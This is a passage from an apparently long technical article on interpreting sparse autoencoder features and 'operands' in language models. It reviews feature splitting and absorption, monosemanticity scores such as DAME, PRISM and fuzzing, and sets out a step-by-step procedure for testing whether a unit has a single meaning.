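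The team subtracted the Arabic feature's contribution from the neurons and ran the rest of the model. Predictions of Arabic tokens got worse where the feature was strongly active and, to a lesser extent, where it was about half as active. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts share. The weakest activations, which are well below half strength, might behave differently.

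For a broader comparison, Adam Jermyn, one of the team, rated 162 entries and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn interpreted each one from its whole range of activation and the words it promotes, then separately scored samples from evenly spaced bands of activation. Scores out of 14 covered confidence, consistency and specificity. The median was 12 for the entries and 0 for the neurons, which means Jermyn often couldn't suggest what a neuron represented. Among the entries, samples from stronger bands fitted the interpretation better than those from weaker bands.

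Bricken and colleagues suggest that an entry may point at a slight angle to the feature it should represent. If a read vector is 10 degrees off, the right feature still activates the entry at 98 percent of full strength, but an unrelated feature in the direction of the tilt activates it at 17 percent. The entry then means one thing when strongly active and another when weakly active. Bricken and colleagues accept that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

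### Splitting and absorption

An entry's meaning also depends on which other entries the dictionary contains. In feature splitting, a single entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues' example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-entry dictionary has one entry for base64, while the 4,096-entry dictionary has three, one firing mainly on letters, one on single digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text. The digit entry reflects how the tokenizer joins adjacent digits into one token. A single-digit token is therefore never followed by another digit, and this entry favors digits as the next token much less than the letter entry does.

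The single base64 entry fires on both letters and digits, so telling them apart requires looking at the input. The larger dictionary has entries that make this distinction, but none of them represents base64 in general, so the text may still be base64 when the letter entry is off.

*FADE* (2025) compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries and found that descriptions didn't fit the larger one any better, perhaps because finer distinctions are harder to put into words.

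*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines feature absorption as a general feature failing to fire on specific cases where other features take over its role. In its example, a feature for "Paris" absorbs information about the word's first letter. A feature for words that begin with P would then fire on "Peru" and "pencil" but not on "Paris".

The penalty on total activation encourages this mixing. Suppose every token that begins with P adds a vector p to the model's activations, and the token "Paris" also adds a vector q, where p and q are perpendicular and have length 1. If each has its own feature, with a decoder vector of length 1, reconstructing p + q takes a total activation of 2. If the Paris feature's decoder vector instead points halfway between p and q, that feature can reconstruct the sum alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact,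 but the second has a lower penalty.

Absorption makes an inactive entry ambiguous, because the P entry can be off either when a word begins with another letter or when the word is "Paris". Absorption can also produce weak activations that mean the same as strong ones. If the Paris entry writes the Paris direction but only half of the "begins with P" direction, the P entry has to supply the other half, so it is weakly active on a word that certainly begins with P.

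The Arabic entry has a similar gap. It did not fire on five examples of "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic entry fired on exactly those examples, which could be absorption or splitting.

Zhang and Wang also describe pairs of entries that fire in different contexts but write nearly the same thing. In their example, one entry fired on "the" (316 tokens) and the other on possessives such as "whose" (57 tokens), with only seven tokens in common. Yet adding either entry's write vector where both were off raised the model's score for the same test word, "aim", by a similar amount. Labelling these entries by what they write would hide the difference between them, as it would for Oskin's operands.

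### Scoring more than 600 autoencoders

Zhang and Wang want each dictionary entry to have a single meaning and also to be an "atomic interpretable unit", one that an explanation can credit directly without breaking it down further. In their ideal dictionary, entries and concepts correspond one to one, every entry is used, and only a few are active on any input.

Some entries contribute far more than others, so Zhang and Wang rank them by dominance. An entry's share of the activation on input x is

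ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

and its dominance is the average of this share over all tokens. They divide the entries into quarters by dominance and sample 20 from each. The quarters group entries, not activations, so the top quarter needn't contain the strongest activations. An entry that supplies half of the total on 1 percent of tokens, and is otherwise off, has a dominance of 0.5 percent. One that supplies a steady 1 percent on every token has twice that, although it is never strong.

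For each sampled entry, a language model reads the 20 passages with the highest activations, without the activation values, and writes a short description. Zhang and Wang sort other passages into groups with strong, medium and weak activations. The language model then receives one passage from each group, with the most active token highlighted, and uses the description to rank the three by activation strength. The entry's score, called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), is the share of 20 such rankings that are entirely correct. Random guessing would score about 17 percent.

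The test covers weak activations less thoroughly than this suggests. According to the appendix, the strong group is the 20 passages ranked just below the ones used to write the description, the medium group is the next 20, and the weak group is the bottom 20, which can include passages where the entry is off. For an entry that fires in 1,000 passages, the medium group would be ranks 41 to 60, and the test would skip the 920 passages between that group and the weak one. An entry must also fire in at least 80 passages. A typical sample has 1,600 passages of 16 tokens each, so entries as rare as the Arabic one wouldn't qualify.

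Zhang and Wang scored autoencoders of seven designs, mostly for small models of 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The standard ReLU design uses the equations given earlier. TopK keeps only the k largest activations on each input, and BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether an entry is on and how strongly. Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and P-anneal autoencoders change the form of the penalty during training.

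| Design | DAME, most dominant quarter | DAME, least dominant quarter | Median active entries per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 69.9% | 49 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 66.5% | 50 |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.6% | 100 |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | 72.3% | 292 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | 62.1% | 354 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | 682 |
| Gated | 60.8% | 60.6% | 1,383 |

Across all the autoencoders, the most dominant quarter of entries averaged 61.8 percent and the rest 64.1 percent. The gap is small, and about a third of the autoencoders didn't have it. It remained at about two points when Zhang and Wang compared entries that fire equally often. They suspect that the JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders lack it only because their settings left too many entries active at once. When they controlled the number of active entries in artificial data, all 15 JumpReLU autoencoders had the gap, but only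 3 of 15 Gated ones did.

Because the artificial data contained known concepts, Zhang and Wang could also check what the entries respond to. Entries in the top quarter had an average correlation of 0.62 with the best-matching "A or B", 0.45 with the best single concept and 0.14 with the best "A and B". We would expect this pattern from polysemantic units with local meanings, which fire for one thing on some inputs and another thing on others. But the other entries weren't much better at isolating concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that an entry fires only when one particular concept is present, the top quarter scored about 0.09 and the rest about 0.11. These autoencoders mostly failed to separate the concepts, so the results may not apply to more successful ones.

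### What the training figures predict

DAME takes a lot of computation, so developers often judge an autoencoder during training by three figures that need less: the share of entries that almost never fire, the number active on each input, and the squared error of the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang combined these into one ranking and compared it with DAME. The rank correlation was 0.71 for the most dominant quarter of entries and 0.36 for entries overall. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 50 percent for the dominant quarter and 13 percent overall.

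Both of Zhang and Wang's correlations rest on the same kind of question, with a strong, a medium and a weak passage, and differ only in which entries they include. The training figures are therefore a better guide to dominant entries than to the dictionary as a whole, but the comparison doesn't show whether they track meaning better at strong activations than at weak ones. Zhang and Wang go beyond what they measured when they recommend the combined figure to people who care mainly about "a feature's strongest activations". The training figures are also a poor way to choose the best configuration, since only one or two of the ten best by the combined figure were among the ten best by DAME.

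Ranking entries by importance can cause problems of its own. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which a few huge activations put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along one direction. Each training run rebuilt that direction from a different set of entries. Of the 50 most important entries, 47 on average had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. Handling that direction separately made the top entries much more consistent across runs. If this also happens in the models Zhang and Wang studied, some dominant entries may score badly because they jointly rebuild one large direction, not because each represents several concepts.

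### Can an interpreter ignore weak activations?

People usually label an entry from its strongest activations. Whether they can treat the rest as noise depends partly on what those activations do to the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses a standard approximation for the effect of a small edit. For the removal of one entry on one input, it becomes

change in output ≈ −fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

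where fᵢ is the entry's activation, dᵢ is its write vector and g is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each of the layer's activations.

If sensitivity is about the same everywhere, an activation's effect is proportional to its size, so weak activations matter less. Sensitivity is nearly uniform in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, where an entry directly affects the score of each possible next token. Weak activations can still add up if their write vectors point in similar directions. If each write vector has length 1, a hundred entries at 0.1 add up to a vector of length 1 when the write vectors are perpendicular and length 10 when they all point the same way. A single entry at 5 adds a vector of length 5.

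*Beyond Input Activations* (2025) provides some evidence that most weak activations have little influence. About 103 entries were active on each example, and the gradients suggested that only a few of the weakly active ones affected the output. But strong activation didn't guarantee influence either. The formula multiplies activation by sensitivity, so an entry at 0.2 where the sensitivity is 10 changes the output by 2, while an entry at 5 where the sensitivity is 0.1 changes it by only 0.5. For the same reason, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* points out, an entry can track a behaviour closely across many texts without affecting it much.

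There is also little difference between a weakly active feature and one that is off. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined features that had been active and then turned off. Typically only 10 to 20 percent had clearly negative readings, and a larger share were close to zero. Discarding weak activations would move the cutoff, but many features might still fall just above or below it.

TopK autoencoders, which discard weak activations, score higher than standard ReLU autoencoders in the least dominant quarter but slightly lower in the most dominant one. Discarding weak activations might be expected to improve scores if they were mostly noise, but this comparison is weak evidence either way because the two sets of autoencoders also differ in other ways, including the models they cover.

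It seems reasonable to ignore weak activations when first labeling a feature, since most of them probably have little effect individually. But a claim that the feature has only one meaning should account for them, because other meanings are most likely to appear there. A feature can also mix meanings at similar strengths, as Ait Hou and Hwa found with autoencoder features that barely distinguished between two senses of a word.

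Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, and removing an entry everywhere combines the effects of its strong and weak activations. A more direct experiment would set an entry to zero only where it is weakly active, and compare how much predictions worsen with the effect of removing the same amount of activation from other entries. If predictions got worse mainly on text that fits the label, the weak activations would have the same meaning as the strong ones. If they got worse mainly on some other coherent kind of text, that would point to a second meaning. If they got no worse than in the comparison, the case for calling the weak activations noise would be much stronger.

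## How to test whether an operand has one meaning

A label based on an operand's strongest activations can miss other things that turn the operand on, as happens with autoencoder features. Finding out whether it has only one meaning takes several steps, and nobody seems to have published a test that includes all of them. The procedure below is a synthesis of methods that researchers have mostly applied to neurons, autoencoder features and image models:

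1. Record the operand's own values, separately from the unit's output.
2. Check that the values vary.
3. Sample firings from the operand's whole range.
4. Sort the contexts into groups before anyone proposes a label.
5. Check whether any group depends on a shared word.
6. Describe the groups and test the descriptions on unseen text.
7. Test what the operand does to the model's predictions in each group.
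8. Repeat the steps on random operands and on operands with known meanings.

Oskin's papers cover the first two steps and parts of some others. Most of the evidence about the remaining steps comes from other kinds of unit.

### Recording and sampling the firings

Suppose a unit computes "A and B", and A fires on 1 percent of tokens. Half of those firings are on contract clauses, 30 percent on recipe quantities and 20 percent on guitar chords. If B is on only in legal documents, "A and B" fires only on contracts. The output would pass a test for a single meaning even though A has three, so A's firings need to be recorded separately from the output's.

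Saving the reading that goes into the sigmoid also helps. The sigmoid turns readings of 4 and 8 into 0.982 and 0.9997, which are hard to tell apart in a crisp operand. The readings themselves might show that contracts activate A more strongly than recipes do.

An operand that never varies has no meaning to test. The selective count excludes such operands, but it also excludes detectors that fire very rarely. It is safer to count firings in a large body of text and keep any operand with enough firings to sample. For B, the only relevant tokens are those where A is on, because B has almost no effect on the output elsewhere.

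The number of firings to sample depends on how rare a meaning one is willing to miss. If a meaning accounts for 5 percent of an operand's firings, the chance that n random firings all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36 percent for 20 firings. It takes 59 firings to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the meaning at least once. It takes 124 to have the same chance of seeing it at least three times, which is closer to what someone would need to notice a pattern. If the meaning accounts for only 1 percent of firings, it takes 299 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

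These figures assume random firings, but many published tests use the strongest ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on more than 500 autoencoder features. A language model described each feature from a set of examples, and the researchers tested the description on 100 passages where the feature was active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it was not. Descriptions based on the strongest activations were better at ruling out inactive passages but missed more of the active ones, especially the weak ones. Descriptions based on the whole range missed fewer, but some were too broad to be useful. One would expect this if a single sentence had to cover several meanings, which is a good reason to group the contexts before describing them.

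Sampling by tenths is less useful for a crisp operand because nearly all its firings are close to 1. One can instead take a random sample of values above 0.9 and a separate sample of values between 0.1 and 0.9.

### Grouping the contexts without a label

Someone who already believes that A detects legal text may dismiss the recipes as noise. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) describes a method that avoids this by sorting texts automatically before labelling them. PRISM ranks 512-token passages by a unit's average activation and takes 1,000 from the top 1 percent. A sentence encoder turns each passage into a vector, with similar passages close together, and k-means sorts the vectors into five groups. A language model then reads 20 passages from each group, with the most active tokens marked, and writes a label for the group.

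OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities, personal experiences and the indefinite article. Kopf and colleagues measure how polysemantic a unit is by the average similarity between its five labels, with low similarity suggesting several meanings. Every label counts equally, so a label based on 1 percent of the passages affects the result as much as one based on 90 percent.

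PRISM would need changes to work on operands. An operand that is fully on for a single token adds only about 0.002 to the average over 512 tokens, so the ranking favours activity that persists through a passage. If an operand fires in only 0.2 percent of passages, four-fifths of the top 1 percent will be passages where it is off. An encoder that compares whole passages will also tend to group them by topic, so it could split a comma detector's passages into separate groups, such as sports news and recipes. Using short contexts centred on the firing token would reduce all three problems.

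The order of the steps matters too. *NeuronScope* (2026) also treats a neuron's firings as a mixture of meanings, but it starts with broad explanations from a language model, breaks them into simpler parts and groups those parts. If the initial explanations leave out a meaning, the later steps may never recover it.

Once the groups are settled, a single number can summarise their shares p:

effective number of meanings = 1 / Σp²

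Σp² is the chance that two random firings belong to the same group. For A it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so A has 1/0.38, or about 2.6, effective meanings. Three equal groups would give exactly 3. A split of 97, 2 and 1 percent gives 1.06, which looks like a single meaning even though 3 percent of the firings belong to other groups. The shares are therefore also worth reporting.

If two groups share a word, the operand could be detecting that word. Ait Hou and Hwa's comparison of synonyms with different senses of one word can check this, although they applied it to neurons and autoencoder features, not operands. If A's two largest groups shared only a word, merging them would reduce A's effective number of meanings from 2.6 to 1.5.

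### Testing a description on unseen text

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) made name-then-predict scoring widely known. As Zhang and Wang describe the method, GPT-4 read five 64-token excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. Given only that explanation, it then guessed the neuron's activation, from 0 to 10, on every token of other excerpts. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI noted that a short explanation might fail to capture a polysemantic neuron.

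A neuron's description can score high even when the neuron has more than one meaning. In one version of the test, half of the excerpts were among those that activated the neuron most strongly, so a meaning that appeared only at weaker activations would have little effect on the score. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma 3 model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its description scored 0.93. *DUNE*'s method divided this neuron into 24 subunits with narrower patterns. Mathematics and everyday prose are hard to count as one meaning, although the 24 subunits don't necessarily have 24 different meanings.

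Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that need less computation and use a description to make yes-or-no predictions. In detection, a language model reads the description and a passage, then decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. A description that names the right word but ignores its context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. Across 81 descriptions, fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings, compared with 0.60 for the older simulation method and 0.59 for detection.

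Tests of this kind often use as many active examples as inactive ones, which can make a description look far more precise than it is. Suppose a description predicts 90 percent of A's firings (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95 percent of the tokens where A is off (its specificity). For 10,000 tokens:

| | Balanced test | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens where A fires | 5,000 | 100 |
| Tokens where A is off | 5,000 | 9,900 |
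| Firings correctly predicted | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Precision (share of predicted firings that are right) | 95% | 15% |

The description is equally good in both columns, but A is much rarer in natural text, so false alarms outnumber correct predictions. The problem is worse for autoencoder features. Paulo and colleagues say that active examples make up less than 0.01 percent of a feature's relevant contexts, and at that rate precision would be about 0.2 percent.

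To reach 90 percent precision on natural text with the same sensitivity, a description of A would have to reject 99.9 percent of the tokens where A is off. Testing it on 100 inactive examples isn't enough to establish this. A description that rejects only 99 percent has a 37 percent chance of getting all 100 right, though its precision on natural text would be 48 percent. About 3,000 random inactive tokens without a false alarm would give 95 percent confidence that the specificity is at least 99.9 percent. A separate set of near misses, such as legal text outside contract clauses, would show where the description is too broad.

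*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests scoring measures by checking how they respond to missing and extra labels for a concept. Several common measures failed, including tests that mix the strongest examples with random ones and tests that use only strongly active inputs. Tests that use only strongly active inputs fail because even the description "any text at all" correctly covers every one of them. AUC, the ranking measure that Oskin used for features such as digits, also failed. Like the balanced test, it does not account for how rare the active examples are.

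PRISM scores labels partly by AUC, which measures how reliably generated texts that fit a label activate the neuron more than control texts do. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single explanations from Bills and colleagues' method. But taking the best of five labels raises the score. When Kopf and colleagues replaced the labels with ones from other neurons, the best of the five still scored 0.65. The average over all five is a fairer measure, at 0.65 for the real labels and 0.52 for those from other neurons. PRISM's labels therefore contain information about the neurons, but comparing the best scores overstates how much they improve on a single explanation.

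Another difficulty is that a score can depend on which examples happen to be in the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored up to about 270 autoencoder features from each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency by the share of variation in the scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if the features always get the same scores and around 0 if they keep no consistent differences. The estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance:

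| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

The two figures are for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Average scores over all the features were fairly stable, so anyone who looks only at averages would miss the problem. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing, which agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' study, was also the most sensitive to rewording.

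Consistency can be low even when individual scores have little noise. If all the features were about equally easy to describe, even small measurement errors would reshuffle their ranking. Either way, a score from a single draw is poor evidence about a particular operand. The test needs several draws, and the spread of the scores is as important as their average. Asking a language model to rank passages by activation, as DAME does, wouldn't help much with a crisp operand, because most of the operand's firings are about equally strong.

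### Scores that need no description

Some scores measure how similar the inputs that activate a unit are to one another, without needing a description of the unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced one such score, the MonoSemanticity score, for autoencoders trained on image models. A separate encoder turns each image into a vector, and the score is a weighted average of the similarity between images that activate the unit. In a large human study, the score agreed with people's perceptions.

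*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) shows that the choice of encoder has a large effect on the score. The average similarity between images is 0.52 with CLIP but only 0.07 with DINOv3, because CLIP's vectors all point in roughly similar directions. A unit that fired at random would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP. Correcting for this baseline, as Oskin corrected for chance when predicting a unit's drivers, would turn a score of 0.6 into 0.17 with CLIP and 0.57 with DINOv3.

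Averaging can also hide separate groups. Suppose half of a unit's images show cats and half show cars, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between them. The average is about 0.5, the same as for a single loose group in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The paper that introduced the score leaves its use on text to future work. An encoder that compares whole passages would cause the same problem on text as it does in PRISM. A comma detector would get a low score because commas appear in passages on every topic.

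Filus and Pokuciński's own measure, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, replaces the separate encoder with the autoencoder's other entries. An entry counts as on for an image if its activation is above its average in training. If Bᵢ and Bⱼ are the sets of entries that are on for two images, the overlap between the images is

overlap = |Bᵢ ∩ Bⱼ| / |Bᵢ ∪ Bⱼ|

An entry's score is the average overlap between pairs of images that turn it on, based on up to 1,000 random pairs. If each image in a pair turns on 30 entries and 10 are the same, the pair turns on 50 different entries in total, so the overlap is 10/50, or 0.2. The idea is that images of the same thing should share other features too. For example, images that activate a detector of bird wings should also activate detectors of beaks and feathers.

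The Tversky and MonoSemanticity scores mostly agreed for autoencoders trained on DINOv3, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. In one disagreement, the Tversky score ranked an entry that responds to islands and musical instruments above one that responds to animals, textures, boats and food, while the MonoSemanticity score ranked them the other way around. Both entries are polysemantic, but the Tversky ranking seems more sensible.

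The Tversky score is biased upward when images turn on few entries, because the two images always share at least the entry being scored. If they share only that entry, the overlap is 1/19 (0.053) when each image turns on 10 entries and 1/127 (0.008) when each turns on 64. This may partly explain why Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores for one type of autoencoder when it allowed only 10 active entries.

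The score could mislead for Oskin's operands for a similar reason. Operands in the most readable model are strongly correlated, so many may be on together regardless of what each one means. Oskin's penalty on those correlations could lower their scores without changing how many meanings any operand has.

The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which Härle and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses labelled concepts instead. As Filus and Pokuciński describe it, the score depends on how well a classifier recognises a concept when features are removed or added. This connects features to concepts people have defined, but it can reveal an unwanted meaning only if the labelled data include examples of it. If the data contained no recipes or guitar chords, A would appear to detect only contracts.

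### Two scores that disagree about the same models

Scores for monosemanticity don't always rank models the same way. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared two such scores on five concept bottleneck models that discover their own concepts. These models turn an image into a list of concepts and then classify it using only that list. Both scores start with the 15 images that activate a concept most strongly and the parts of those images that seem responsible for the activation.

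For the Concept Polysemantic Entropy score, a model that handles both images and text describes each image part in short phrases. Similar phrases are merged, and the score is high if the phrases are spread evenly over many different things. The Visual Polysemanticity Score turns each image part into a vector instead of a phrase, sorts the vectors into two to six clusters, and counts the concept as polysemantic if the clusters are well separated.

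Two models, CFM and MSAE, were among the most polysemantic by the entropy score but the least polysemantic by the visual score. Alshami and colleagues favour the visual score, which they developed. In a study with 45 participants and 60 concepts, they report that it had a correlation of 0.51 with human judgements, compared with 0.18 for the entropy score.

This is some evidence for the visual score, but the researchers say they haven't established that the difference between the correlations is statistically significant. The smaller correlation also has the smaller reported p-value (0.002, against 0.023), which can't happen if both correlations come from the same number of ratings. Alshami and colleagues proposed the visual score partly because the entropy score contradicted earlier findings about these models, so the visual score's agreement with those findings is weaker support than it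 looks.

The two scores can fail in opposite directions. If the phrases "striped wing" and "barred feathers" are not merged, the entropy score counts one visual pattern as two meanings. The visual score depends on meanings forming clusters, so it may not count a concept as polysemantic when its 15 images all show different things.

Results on a different set of images suggest that this could matter in practice. By the visual score, 38 percent of the concepts in a model called D-CBM were polysemantic, compared with 62 percent in DN-CBM. But the average similarity between the image parts for a concept was almost as low in D-CBM (0.194) as in DN-CBM (0.185). Scattered concepts would produce this pattern, though D-CBM's concepts might instead each have one loosely defined meaning.

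It makes sense to calculate both kinds of score for an operand and read the contexts where they disagree. Fifteen contexts are too few. Even a random 15 would miss a meaning that accounts for 5 percent of contexts 46 percent of the time, and the strongest 15 could miss it every time.

### What each meaning does to the output

All of these scores depend on what activates a unit, or on how well someone can describe it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets a higher standard in its example of a neuron for "blue". The neuron should be active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing its activation should make the model's output more or less related to blue.

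Descriptions that meet the first standard may fail the second. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Zhang and Wang, however, describe Bills and colleagues' experiments as showing that the correlation score is a reasonable proxy for a neuron's causal importance. Both findings may be right, because a neuron can affect the output without representing the concept in its description.

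With a set unit, the formula shows what changing an operand should do. If c₁ and c₂ are the write vectors for "A and B" and "A and not B", the unit writes

A × B × c₁ + A × (1 − B) × c₂

Changing one operand by a small or large amount Δ, while holding the other fixed, changes the write by

for A: ΔA × (B × c₁ + (1 − B) × c₂)

for B: ΔB × A × (c₁ − c₂)

The effect of A therefore depends on B. If B is on for contracts and off for recipes and chords, A contributes c₁ in contracts and c₂ in the other two, so even if A has three meanings, it has only two direct effects. In Oskin's learned-gate model, the ordinary GELU part of the unit also uses A's reading. An experimenter has to decide whether to change that part too, and should report the results with and without that change separately.

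The experiment would set A to its usual "off" value on the tokens in one group, leave it alone everywhere else, and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. It would compare this with the effect of a random change of the same size to the residual stream. If turning A off on recipe quantities worsens predictions about recipes more than the random change does, the model uses that meaning. If it doesn't, the recipe firings may be interference that later layers don't use, or other units may carry the same information. The ablations for the two senses of "bank" are close to this design, but nobody seems to have tried it group by group on an operand.

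Paulo and colleagues' intervention score is another way to measure effects. They change a feature while the model is writing, then measure how much more likely another language model finds the feature's description given the resulting text. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, although no simple property of the input explained when it was active. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A strong enough change can force any unit to produce a recognisable effect, so comparisons are fair only between changes of the same strength. A clear effect, like a nameable write vector, doesn't show that the unit has only one kind of trigger.

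### Random operands and known meanings

A procedure that finds one meaning in a trained operand might also find one in a random direction, as happened with BERT, or favour a poorly trained model, as happened with Oskin's readability scores. Testers should therefore repeat the same steps on random read vectors, adjusting each offset so that the random operand fires as often as the real one. If the random operands also produce neat groups and successful descriptions, the results reflect how text clusters rather than what training put into the operand.

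Dravid and colleagues used a similar control when matching neurons. They ran the whole matching procedure on untrained networks with three random initializations and found few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with model size. Kopf and colleagues tried their labelling method on groups of random sentences. The best of five labels had an AUC of 0.68, well below 0.85 but well above the 0.5 expected from a single random label.

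Known cases can be used to check for the opposite mistake, missing a meaning that is there. Oskin's king-and-France unit has operands with intended meanings, but nobody has measured everything else they respond to. A more demanding check would mix firings from two well-understood operands, 95 percent from one and 5 percent from the other, without telling whoever groups them that they are mixed. If the procedure can't find the second operand, it can't rule out a meaning with a 5 percent share. Repeating the check with different proportions would show the smallest share the procedure can detect. Firings from only one of the operands should come out as one group. No published study seems to have done this with operands.

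### How broad can a single meaning be?

The number of meanings also depends on how finely someone divides them. Splitting A's contract clauses into two equal groups, leases and loans, raises its effective number of meanings from 2.6 to 3.9, even though A hasn't changed. Grouping contracts, recipes and guitar chords together as "specialised text" lowers it to 1. A sceptic could conclude that having one meaning reflects the observer's categories rather than the operand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a network's concepts need not match any category that people can readily name.

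Researchers can limit this freedom by deciding in advance what a description has to predict, and how well. They might require it to predict at least 80 percent of A's firings in unseen text, with at least 80 percent of its predicted firings correct. "Specialised text" would fail. If such text makes up a fifth of all tokens and A fires on only 1 percent of all tokens, at most one in 20 of the predicted firings could be correct. Researchers can also use the requirement to decide whether to separate leases from loans. If "contract clauses" predicts A equally well in both, splitting them doesn't improve the predictions.

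A description like "contract clauses, recipe quantities or guitar chords" could still pass easily. Banning the word "or" wouldn't prevent this, since people can always invent a single word for a list. A better test is to write the description from some kinds of context and use it to predict when the operand fires in a kind that was held back. Someone who saw an operand fire on oaks and pines might describe it as detecting trees, and would correctly predict that it fires on birches. Someone who had seen A fire only on contracts and recipes would have no reason to predict guitar chords. For a concept without a name, a simple classifier trained on some of the kinds of context could replace the description.

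Whether an operand counts as having one meaning still depends on the purpose of the test. The description "contract clauses" may be enough for someone who wants to know when the operand fires, but someone who wants to change how the model handles leases also needs to know whether the operand has the same effect on loans. The tester also has to choose a pass mark. If the description has to predict only 80 percent of firings, an operand could pass with a fifth of its firings on something else, so anyone concerned about rarer meanings would have to set the mark higher.
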